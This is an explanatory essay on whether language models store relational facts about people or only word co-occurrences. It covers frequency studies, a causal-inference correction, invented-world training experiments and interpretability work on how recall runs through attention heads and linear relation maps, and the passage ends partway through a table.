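Without a passage to read, a chatbot has to answer a question about a person using facts stored in its weights. A correct answer shows little about what the weights hold, because a model may produce "Lisbon" either because it has stored the person's birthplace or because the person's name often appears near that word in the training text. Researchers have therefore compared models' answers, especially their mistakes, with word counts from that text.

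### Names that give the answer away

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, a test that turns triples into sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Canada is ___". A model passes if its most likely word for the blank is the right one. BERT had no training in answering questions, but it did well enough that Petroni and colleagues suggested language models might serve as knowledge bases.

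Nina Poerner and colleagues replied in 2020 that BERT often guessed answers from the sound of a name. Someone with an Italian-sounding name probably speaks Italian, and a model can guess that without having learned anything about the person. BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the questions whose answers were easy to guess.

Such a guess can be sensible. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi. A model with no information about him can reasonably guess from his Italian name that he was born in Rome, which is correct. But it would give the same answer for an Enrico Fermi born in Buenos Aires.

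Both papers are dated, since BERT was released in 2018 and is tiny by current standards. The problem they raise remains, because a test score can't distinguish a lucky guess from a stored fact. Any test of what a model has stored about real people has to account for what the model can guess from their names.

### Counts and mistakes

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, related a model's ability to answer a factual question to the number of training documents associated with that question. A model that learned only relational facts would show this pattern, as would one that learned mere associations. Most documents that mention Anna Berg together with the fraud trial also state what she did there, so a model trained on more of them has more chances to learn her role.

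Mistakes are more informative, because the most frequent word can differ from the true answer. Kang and Choi (2023) studied GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models from 2021 with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*. The models' training text is public, so Kang and Choi could count how many documents in it contain the subject of a question together with each possible answer.

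Their best-known example is a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" only 19 times. The example is hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues later cited it as something models do, but Kang and Choi made it up to explain their hypothesis. (The Kang and Choi conference slides have another hypothetical model marry Barack Obama to Hillary.) These are real mistakes by GPT-J, with the document counts in brackets:

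| Question | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. This share rose from 0% for the facts with the strongest co-occurrence to 95% for those with the weakest. Most of that rise follows from how the share is measured, because no word can appear more often than a right answer found in every document about the subject, and almost any word appears more often than a right answer hardly ever found there.

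Another comparison in the paper is more convincing. For the rarest facts, the right answer appeared in about 1% of the documents that mention the subject, while GPT-J's wrong answer appeared in 26% of them on average. A wrong answer picked at random would presumably appear in far fewer. But London and Tokyo appear in documents about all sorts of people, so GPT-J may have answered "London" because the word is common after "was born in", without linking it to Tim Mitchell in particular. The documents were also counted by name, so some of the 246 may be about other Tim Mitchells.

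Kang and Choi also built a program that only counts. Given a list of all the right answers for one relation, it picks the one that appears most often with the subject. It got about 60% right, the same as GPT-J when choosing from the same list. The list supplies part of the relation, because the list for birthplaces contains only places. Still, a model could score 60% on this version of LAMA without distinguishing where someone was born from where they worked.

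Larger models did better overall, but they still did worse on rare facts than on common ones. This was also true of GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to use counts from GPT-J's training text in place of counts from GPT-4's. The developers of today's frontier models don't publish their training text either, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison properly.

### From correlation to cause

The direct way to find out whether counts cause answers is to change the counts, retrain the model and see whether its answers change. This is expensive, so Elazar and colleagues estimated the effects from existing data. They considered three shortcuts:

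- **Exact match:** the model repeats the answer from a sentence it has memorised.
- **Wording and answer:** it gives the answer that most often goes with the wording, such as "was born in", whoever the question is about.
- **Subject and answer:** it gives the answer that most often goes with the subject, whatever the question asks. For Barack Obama that would be Chicago, even when the question is where he was born.

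The last of these is the association that matters most here, since it ignores the relation altogether. To estimate its effect, one has to remove the influence of anything that affects both the counts and the answers. Truth is an obvious candidate. True answers appear with their subjects more often, and models also give them more often for other reasons. The standard correction is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

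where X is the suspected cause, Y is the model's answer and Z is whatever affects both. The expression do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of just observing it.

An invented example shows what the correction does. The table gives the share of cases in which a model gives a particular answer:

| | It is the subject's most frequent companion | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | 60% | 40% |
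| The answer is false | 20% | 0% |

Suppose that three quarters of the most frequent companions are true answers, compared with a quarter of the others. Suppose also that the model gives the most frequent companions 50% of the time and the others 10% of the time, a gap of 40 points. If the two groups are the same size, half of all the answers are true. Reweighting each group so that half its answers are true changes the rates to 40% and 20%, which narrows the gap to 20 points. The other 20 points arose because true answers tend to be frequent companions.

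Elazar and colleagues found significant effects of the shortcuts in the 32 models they studied, all of which fill in blanks as BERT does. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it depends on a causal diagram they drew by hand, and the estimate will be wrong if the diagram omits an influence. A significant effect also doesn't rule out other influences, since the same model can rely on a count for one person and a stored fact for another.

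### Which facts a model picks up in training

Most counts of this kind match strings, so they miss passages that call Berg "the reporter" and include passages about other people with her name. In *LMEnt* (2025; journal version July 2026), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues fixed this for all of English Wikipedia by combining hyperlinks, entity linking and coreference to mark which entity each of 400 million mentions refers to. They then trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on the text and saved thousands of intermediate versions.

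How often the subject and the answer appeared in the same passage correlated with accuracy better than how often either appeared alone, or how many people viewed their Wikipedia pages. The models answered 7.4% of the questions in a test dominated by obscure facts, but 66% of those about pairs that frequently appear together. Larger models did better on the frequent pairs and hardly any better on the rare ones. (In a clause that belongs to a different question, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, report that co-occurrence also correlates with how well a linear map approximates a model's recall.)

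But frequency did not fully determine which facts the model learned and kept. During training, the 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only one to ten times, and forgot others where they had appeared together more than a thousand times. How passages referred to the entities may be part of the reason. Among frequent facts, those the model got right had a somewhat larger share of passages that named both entities, using "Donald Trump", for example, rather than "the 47th president" or "he".

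If explicit names do help, court reports could pose a problem, because German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name and the reporter's byline may be the only full name on the page. Training data made up of such pages would contain many explicit mentions of Bernklau and few of the people whose crimes he described. This explanation is speculative, and the finding it rests on is only a correlation.

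Gottesman and colleagues also tested how easily a sentence in the prompt overrides a stored fact. For example, the model was given "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" to complete. It was less likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had often appeared together in training. It was also less likely to repeat a false answer that had itself often appeared with the subject. A model that had learned only how often words appear together should have accepted such an answer more readily. Perhaps the model had learned how the answer and the subject are actually related, which would make the false statement conflict with more of what it had stored. Other differences between frequent and rare pairs could also explain this result.

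These experiments treat a fact as a subject and an answer, leaving out the relation between them. They show which pairs a model can use to answer a question, but they were not designed to test whether the model would confuse two relations between the same pair.

The influence of counts may also change during training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a token for something in a scene helps a model predict the matching word in speech to children. At first, the gains in prediction largely followed how often the two tokens had appeared together. In transformers, later gains diverged from these counts. In LSTMs, an older type of network, the gains followed the counts more and more closely but stayed small. These were small models learning about words and scenes, so the result is only suggestive for facts about people.

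### Why rewording helps

In 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models from scratch on short biographies of invented people, to avoid the difficulties of real text. Each biography gave the person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and city of work. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half.

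When every person had a single biography in fixed wording, the models could recite the biographies but answered almost no questions about the people in the second half. They answered most of these questions when the training text included several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order.

Suppose a biography always reads "Anna Berg was born in Lund. She studied law at Uppsala." A model can predict "Uppsala" from all the preceding text, including Lund and law, so it doesn't need to connect the university with her name alone. If the sentence order and wording vary between versions, only her name reliably comes before "Uppsala", so the easiest way to predict the word is to associate the university with the name.

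Probes supported this explanation. In models trained on varied biographies, a nearly linear probe could read a person's attributes from the activation at the name, before the text had mentioned any of them. In models trained on only one version of each biography, the probe could read them only from later tokens, often just before the model had to write them. Such a model contains the information but can't retrieve it from a question that gives only the name.

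The biographies also help distinguish an association from a relational fact, because each mentions two cities. A model that had only linked Berg's name to both cities could not identify which was her birthplace. The models trained on varied text could answer such questions, so they had learned more than which words go with each name.

### Invented countries

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to train the two kinds of knowledge separately. They invented a world of 20 countries, each with one capital that is famous for one animal, and put these facts into two kinds of text. The Narrative text states each fact outright in ten wordings, such as "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria". The Referencing text conveys the facts only indirectly, through the colour puzzle described earlier, in which Andoria's capital is green and only one of four cities is green, and through multiple-choice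 questions whose answer is a letter.

They then fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on this new text. Models trained on the Narrative text preferred the right city but largely ignored "not": their comparison ratio was high and their negation ratio close to 1. Models trained on the Referencing text did well on both ratios. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly:

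| Question | Llama 3 8B, Narrative | Llama 3 8B, Referencing | Gemma 7B, Narrative | Gemma 7B, Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Reverse: which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Indirect: which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
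| Two-hop: which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

Model size made little difference. Llama 3 70B answered 35.0% of the two-hop questions after training on the Narrative text and 91.2% after training on the Referencing text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model learns mostly co-occurrence from ordinary statements but learns the facts from the indirect text.

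This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results better than it first appears to. The Narrative text was also varied, and training on it was enough for a model to answer direct questions perfectly, but not to use those answers for anything else.

#### Could the models simply be bad at negation?

The Referencing condition largely rules out the possibility that the Narrative models knew the facts and failed the negation ratio only because they handle "not" poorly. The Narrative and Referencing versions of a model start with the same weights, and the Referencing version passes, so the original model must have been able to process negation.

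Training on the Narrative text could still have created a habit that hides the fact. After training on "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" many times, a model may produce "Copperton" almost automatically when given most of that sentence, with or without "not". The other tests are evidence against this being the full explanation, because the same models did poorly on them even though most don't involve negation or repeat the trained sentences. However, the Narrative model did better than chance on two-hop questions. It was right 38.8% of the time, while guessing among the 20 animals would be right about 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues accept that it had weakly learned the facts.

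#### Are 20 pairs of facts enough?

With 20 two-hop questions, 38.8% is about 8 right answers and 92.5% is about 18 or 19. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance, and it appears in three models.

Twenty pairs of the same type can't show how far the result extends. A second experiment used real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combine several facts, Llama 3 8B scored 27.4% before the extra training, 61.3% after plain statements and 74.6% after Referencing text. For the 70B model, the figures were 49.7%, 77.9% and 85.7%. Referencing text still did better, but its advantage shrank from more than 50 points to 13 for the 8B model and 8 for the 70B model. Plain statements also helped much more than in the invented world, perhaps because the models already had some of these facts or related ones.

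#### What differed between the texts

The two texts differ in more than co-occurrence. Two of the three Referencing templates are multiple-choice questions, so the Referencing models were trained to answer questions, while the Narrative models were trained only on statements. According to the appendix, training on this format makes the multiple-choice score meaningless, so the 98.8% should be disregarded unless those templates were left out. This training could also have improved scores on the other questions, although all the models were given five worked examples before each test.

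The Referencing text removes less co-occurrence than a single passage suggests. Copperton is in every passage about Andoria's capital, while the three other cities are random. If those three come from the other 19 capitals and change each time, each one appears in only about 16% of these passages, so a program that counted across the whole text would easily find Copperton. The important difference may be what the model has to predict. The last word in the colour puzzle is "green", so producing "Copperton" after "Andoria" doesn't help the model there.

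The invented world also lacks the kind of rival association that makes Bernklau's case difficult. Each country is paired with one city, and each city with one animal, so a model with flexible two-way links between Andoria and Copperton and between Copperton and the lion could answer the two-hop question without representing "capital of" or "famous for". A harder test would give Andoria a second city, such as its largest port, and give the capital a second animal, one that it has banned. The Referencing models might well pass, given their negation ratios, but the accuracy table shows only that they can use what they learned far more flexibly than the Narrative models can.

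#### Where the training changed the model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the new knowledge by restoring the original weights one layer after another, first from the bottom of the network up and then from the top down. If accuracy collapses when a group of layers is restored, the training in those layers was necessary for the task.

After Narrative training, answers to direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. After Referencing training, answers to both depended on the lowest third. The direct questions were the same in both cases, so the type of question can't explain why their answers depended on different layers. The same facts were evidently stored in different layers depending on the training text.

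Whether a fact is stored in the lower or the middle layers is not a general test of whether it is relational knowledge or mere association. When the researchers trained only the lowest third of Llama 3 8B on the Narrative text, it scored 40.5% on two-hop questions, hardly better than the 38.8% from training every layer. The lower layers can therefore store an inflexible link just as well if they are the only ones available.

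Training the whole model, restoring the upper two thirds to their original state and training it again on the same text did improve the two-hop score, to 51.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the training penalty. Once the model has learned the co-occurrences, it predicts the text about as well as possible, so the penalty is too small to make it learn much more. Restoring the upper layers erases most of this shortcut, which raises the penalty again, but keeps the weak relational knowledge in the lower layers for the second round of training to build on. Most of the gap remains, and all of these results come from adding facts to trained models, so they may not hold for models learning from scratch on trillions of tokens.

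### Order that comes from counts alone

Word counts can also produce structure that looks much more sophisticated than a list of associated words. Researchers have found that language models arrange concepts in a hierarchy, for example with a direction that separates animals from plants and others that separate birds from fish. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce this arrangement, so the arrangement does not by itself show that a model represents the relation "is a kind of".

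They start from word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one vector, which it learns from the words that appear nearby. These vectors follow from a table with an entry for every pair of words i and j:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)] / ½ [P(i, j) + P(i) × P(j)]

This is close to pointwise mutual information (with natural logarithms) when two words appear together about as often as chance predicts. Nava and Wyart found that the entries shrink steadily as two words get further apart in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. "Tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism", after adjusting for how common each word is.

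A small invented table shows why that produces order:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **flower** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **tree** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **bird** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **fish** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The main directions of the word vectors are the eigenvectors of this table, which are patterns that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and the vectors vary more in directions with larger eigenvalues. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 1.7 and doesn't separate any of the words. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates plants from animals and has an eigenvalue of 1.3. The patterns that separate flower from tree and bird from fish have eigenvalues of 0.5 each. The broad division therefore has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones, even though the table contains only how often words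 appear together.

Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for larger trees under similar conditions. They then found it in word2vec vectors and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small open model from 2024, uses to score possible next tokens. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than versions with the words shuffled. The theory also reproduced a more specific pattern, in which the step from a general concept to a narrower one is nearly at right angles to the general concept. Other researchers had explained this pattern by its usefulness to the model.

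Word counts could arrange people in the same way. Court reporters' names appear near similar words to one another, as do defendants' names, and this might be enough to place the two groups in separate regions. Finding those regions would not show that the model represents reporting on a trial as a relation between a person and an event.

Counts can produce this geometry, but that doesn't prove they are its only source in Gemma. Nava and Wyart examined vectors for single tokens outside any sentence, and they left out words with several meanings. The activations a model computes as it reads can contain much more, including who did what in the sentence.

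### What models hold about named individuals

Few experiments measure stored facts about real people one person at a time. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, did so because European law lets people ask for their personal data to be deleted, and that right is hard to apply to a model if nobody can tell what it has stored. Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, 100 with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Pythia and Qwen3 families and had 410 million to 70 billion parameters.

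For each person, the test covered occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. It put the true value and 100 others into the same sentence, such as "Anna Berg's profession is journalist", and ranked them by how strongly the model favoured each. It then repeated this with ten paraphrases of the sentence.

The ranking includes a correction for the guessing that Poerner and colleagues had found in BERT. With the settings Staufer used, the score for a person h and a value v reduces to

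score(h, v) = average NLL(similar names, v) − NLL(h, v)

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the training penalty from earlier added up over the whole sentence. The similar names are scrambled versions of the real one, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Suppose "journalist" has a penalty of 2.0 with Berg's name and 3.5 with the scrambled names, while "teacher" has 1.8 and 1.9. The model gives "teacher" a higher probability, but "journalist" scores 1.5 and "teacher" scores 0.1, because only the penalty for "journalist" depends much on the name being Berg's.

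The correction is clever but probably incomplete, because "Enaj" no longer sounds like an English first name. Some of what a name suggests about language, birthplace or citizenship may remain after the subtraction and be wrongly counted as memory.

Staufer's strict measure counts a fact only if the true value ranks first in all 11 wordings. The table shows the average percentage of facts that met it, and the number of people for whom none did:

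| Model | Facts, well-known people | Facts, lesser-known people | No facts, well-known people | No facts, lesser-known people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 3 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 13 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Well-known people scored higher in every model, which fits the frequency studies. Model size had a less consistent effect. Llama 3.1 70B reached only 18.7% for the lesser-known people, below the 8B model. Still, larger models tended to favour the facts they had by a wider margin. Mistral Small did so badly that Staufer suspects its developers filtered its training text.

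The result depends heavily on how stable an answer has to be. If one successful wording is enough, Llama 3.1 8B held more than 80% of the facts about well-known people for each of the five properties. This lenient figure may be the relevant one for a deletion request, because a fact that appears in one wording out of eleven is still accessible. The strict figure is a closer measure of belief in the sense of a stable tendency, and by that measure the model often failed to give even famous people's basic details consistently across wordings. None of the people tested was truly obscure, since all of them have Wikidata entries, which most local reporters and nearly all private citizens do not.

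A high rank also doesn't show that the model has the relation right. The false values were a random sample, so a question about a birthplace compared the true city mostly with places unconnected to the person. A bare association between the name and the city would be enough to rank the true city high. A harder test would include the cities where the person worked or died. Staufer's collection of sentences covers 243 properties, including "convicted of", which the experiment didn't use. Using that sentence for court reporters as well as defendants, with the crimes the reporters covered among the possible answers, would come close to testing for the mistake Copilot made about Bernklau.

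## How a model recalls a relation about a person

A model that has stored the relevant fact completes the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the relation "plays" or combined two looser associations, one between Davis and trumpets and the other between "plays the" and instruments. Researchers have traced prompts like this one through the layers of open models to find where the models combine the name and the relation.

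### From the name to the answer

The usual account starts with Kevin Meng and colleagues. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), they reported that MLP blocks in the middle layers store factual associations, and that editing the weights of one such block can change what the model recalls. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then described how the information gets from the name to the answer in GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion):

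1. While the model processes the name, the early MLP blocks add information about the person to the activation at the name's last token. For Davis this might include the trumpet, jazz and his birthplace.
2. Attention carries the relation, here "plays the", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token draws on the activation at the name and extracts one attribute from it.

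The relation reaches the last token before the information about the person does. Geva and colleagues found this by blocking attention a few layers at a time. When they stopped the last token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention in earlier layers to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%.

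In a left-to-right model, the first step cannot depend on the relation, because the model processes "Davis" before it reads "plays". Diffusion language models fill in masked words using the text on both sides, so the relation can affect how they process the name. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that their first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the activations at the name.

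Geva and colleagues examined what the name's activation contains by converting it directly into a ranking of words, which the model normally does only after its last layer. GPT-J's top words for the American footballer Joe Montana included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". They then counted how many of the top 50 words, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share was close to 50% in the upper layers. Switching off the early MLP blocks reduced it by about 88% in GPT-2, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

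That share measures association, because it counts a word regardless of how the word relates to the subject. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The same measure would count "fraud" as an attribute of both the reporter Anna Berg and the defendant Paul Lang.

The relation must affect the answer in the third step, and there is some evidence that it does. When an attention block in GPT-2 extracted the answer, the answer was the top word in the block's output but ranked only about 1,000th on average in the activation at the name, so attention was doing more than copying the most prominent word. Attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. GPT-2 had answered all of the prompts as expected, so for nearly a third of them it must have reached the answer in some other way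 or more gradually.

Later studies suggest that recall does not follow the same stages in every model or for every fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLP blocks matter most in GPT-type models, whereas Qwen models rely more on attention. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), recalling a fact often requires only a scattered subset of the layers, which varies from fact to fact.

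### Adding up separate clues

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that the third step is looser than a lookup, in which the model would retrieve "trumpet" from the name's activation when the prompt calls for an instrument. The paper measured how much each attention head in Pythia-2.8B, an open model, directly adds to the logit of each possible next word, which is the score that the model converts into a probability. The 106 prompts covered ten relations, such as the sport an athlete plays and the country an athlete comes from.

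Some heads, called subject heads, attend mostly to the name and raise the scores of particular attributes regardless of which relation the prompt is about. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads attend to words like "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports at once, mostly regardless of the athlete. Mixed heads do both. The MLP blocks at the last token also raise the scores of many answers of the right type, and the contributions from all these components add up.

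An example with made-up scores shows how this can produce a correct answer:

| Next word | From "Miles Davis" | From "plays the" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| trumpet | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| jazz | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| piano | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| guitar | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Illinois | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The name alone would give "jazz" and the relation alone "guitar", but the sum gives "trumpet", with a probability of about 67% among these five words. The first column lists associations with Davis and the second lists things that people play, so no number in the table represents the fact that Davis plays the trumpet.

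Pythia's rankings show traces of both lists. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the top word was "football", and "golf", "baseball" and "quarterback" came third to fifth. Golf is a sport but not the one Brady is known for, and quarterback is his position rather than a sport. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding several simple clues may be easier for models than carrying out a chain of steps, and that leaving some probability on wrong answers has little effect on their performance.

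The same arithmetic can turn a correct association into a false accusation. Suppose Berg's name adds 4 to the score for "journalism" and 3 to the score for "fraud", and "was convicted of" adds 2 to the score for every crime. "Fraud" then scores 5 and "journalism" 4, so the model completes the sentence with "fraud". Neither association is wrong, since Berg does have a connection to fraud and people are convicted of crimes.

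### What a sum cannot do

Better scores would not always solve this problem. Suppose that Berg was born in Lund and works in Oslo, while Lang was born in Oslo and works in Lund. Let p be how strongly a name favours Lund over Oslo, and q how strongly a relation does. To answer all four questions correctly by adding, a model needs

p(Berg) + q(born in) > 0

p(Berg) + q(works in) < 0

p(Lang) + q(born in) < 0

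p(Lang) + q(works in) > 0

Adding the first and last lines shows that the four quantities sum to more than zero, but adding the middle two shows that they sum to less than zero. No set of scores can satisfy both conditions, so a model that gets all four questions right must combine the name and the relation in some way other than a plain sum.

The prompts in *Summing Up the Facts* don't include cases like this. Each athlete has one sport, one league and one country, and these are different types of answer, so a sum is enough. But the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on varied biographies could distinguish people's cities of birth from their cities of work, and they probably couldn't have done this for so many people by addition alone.

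Chughtai and colleagues allow that Pythia may do more than add independent clues. They found that the relation sometimes influences how strongly a subject head attends to the name, and that information about the subject spreads to the words of the relation, where mixed heads read it. Either mechanism could provide the missing combination of subject and relation. They did not measure how much each contributes, and they describe the boundary between mixed heads and other heads as fuzzy.

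### One map for each relation

A different approach ignores the individual heads and asks whether a simple formula can replace everything the model does between the name and the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used a linear relational embedding (LRE), an idea from a 2001 paper by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton:

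object ≈ W · subject + b

Here "subject" is the middle-layer activation at the last token of the name, and "object" is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the next word. Each relation has its own W and b. In GPT-J each activation has 4,096 numbers, so W is a grid of almost 17 million numbers and b is a list of 4,096.

The researchers derive W and b from the model's own behaviour. For an example such as Miles Davis, they calculate how much each number in the object would change if each number in the subject changed slightly. The resulting grid, the Jacobian J, gives the best straight-line approximation near that example. With a single number in place of each activation, the method is easy to follow. If a subject of 3 gives an object of 7, and a small increase in the subject raises the object by twice as much, the line is 2 × subject + 1. Hernandez and colleagues average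 the results over eight examples of the relation:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of (objectᵢ − Jᵢ · subjectᵢ)

They then multiply W by a constant, 2.25 in one set of GPT-J experiments, because the averaged grid underestimates how much the object changes.

The main measure of success is faithfulness, which is how often the formula and the full model give the same top word for subjects outside the eight examples. A second measure, causality, tests whether the formula can be used to change the model's answer. For example, the researchers use W in reverse to calculate what change to Davis's activation should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", the instrument the musician Cat Stevens played. They then make that change and check whether the model answers "guitar".

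Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts the model got right. For 48% of the relations, a linear map matched the model's answers for most subjects. GPT-J had named 69 companies' chief executives correctly, but no linear method they tried matched more than 6% of those answers. Rohweder and colleagues found a similarly wide range on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, from 87.5% for countries' capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers.

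Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look, because faithfulness is measured only on the first token of an answer. Rohweder and colleagues point out that when they asked OLMo where 91 people had studied, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of them. A map that returned "University" for everyone would count as faithful in all 54 cases, even though it identified no university.

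Where a map does work, it can recover a fact that the model still stores after a false statement has changed its answer. For example, Hernandez and colleagues told GPT-J twice that the capital of England was Oslo and then had it complete the sentence again. Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top word was the true answer in 2% of cases. Applying the map for the relation to the activations at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer in 54%.

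### Frequent pairs and linear maps

To investigate why some relations have good maps and others do not, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of the maps with the training text in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They used GPT-J and two OLMo models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data is public. For the OLMo models, they counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same stretch of text the model processed during training, so they could count pairs up to any given stage of training.

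Across relations, the average count correlated with causality at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Counting only the subjects gave 0.66, and counting only the objects 0.59, so it seems to matter that the two appear together. The maps became nearly perfect, with an average causality above 0.9, once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Average joint appearances needed |
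|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

It made little difference when in training a relation reached the threshold. The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many joint appearances as the larger one, though three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

These are averages over a whole relation, so a thousand articles about one reporter and one crime would not necessarily produce a map. The thresholds are also not strict requirements. OLMo 7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The map for this relation worked only 44% of the time, so the model must recall many constellations in a way the map doesn't capture.

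Merullo and colleagues counted every joint appearance of a pair, whatever the text said about it, on the grounds that these are usually a good proxy for statements of the fact. This is reasonable for France and Paris but much less safe for reporters and the crimes they cover. If frequency helps build a linear map, it may do so for misleading pairs as well as true ones.

Raw counts were weaker predictors in the later study. Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B correlated at 0.46 with the number of joint appearances and at 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. These figures suggest that frequency is only part of the explanation. They don't contradict those of Merullo and colleagues, because the two studies used different models, measures of the map's quality and kinds of correlation.

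### Distinct relations or broad properties?

A map that works well for "plays the instrument" seems to show that the model represents playing an instrument as a relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each map to the subjects of every other relation. A map that captures a single relation should fail on the others.

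Many maps worked best on their own relation, but quite a few also worked on others. For example, the dataset includes three relations for the gender that a model associates with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. The maps for these relations were largely interchangeable, with a faithfulness of around 0.65 on one another's subjects, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the map fitted to characteristics. Maps for the country of a landmark and the main language of a country also worked on each other's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as "country of X" or "gender of X", rather than distinct relations.

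Two further results support this reading. The 47 maps together contain about 788 million numbers, but a shared network with less than a million could do their work, and did it better than maps that the researchers had compressed one by one. The maps must therefore have a lot in common. When Christ and colleagues asked such a network to produce a map for a new relation, it succeeded only if the training set contained a relation so similar that the two maps were practically interchangeable. (Arithmetic was an exception: the network produced maps for new operations like "plus 6" that were right about 96% of the time.)

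The main experiments used GPT-J, and the same groups of interchangeable maps appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. The researchers designed their larger set of 79 relations to include overlaps, so that set can't show how common overlaps are. Most of the interchangeable relations also apply to different kinds of subject, so they don't give conflicting answers. For example, a single map can correctly return the gender associated with an occupation and the gender associated with a degree.

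The conclusion would be worrying for court reports, where "accused of" and "reported on" both link people to crimes. If a model's map for "accused of" extracts something like "crime that goes with X", it would return fraud both for Lang, who stood trial, and for Berg, who wrote about the trial. This is an inference from maps for other relations, and there seems to be no published test of these two. It also applies only to the part of recall that a linear map captures.

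The closest test comes from Rohweder and colleagues, who looked at relations that do compete. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so that the same country has two different answers of the same type. They then took the maps for the two relations apart, and combined the constant b from one with the part that depends on the subject, W · subject, from the other. They did the same for the sport and the playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows how often each combination gave the right answer for the relation that supplied b:

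| Relation supplying b | Subjects | With its own W | With the other relation's W | With b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
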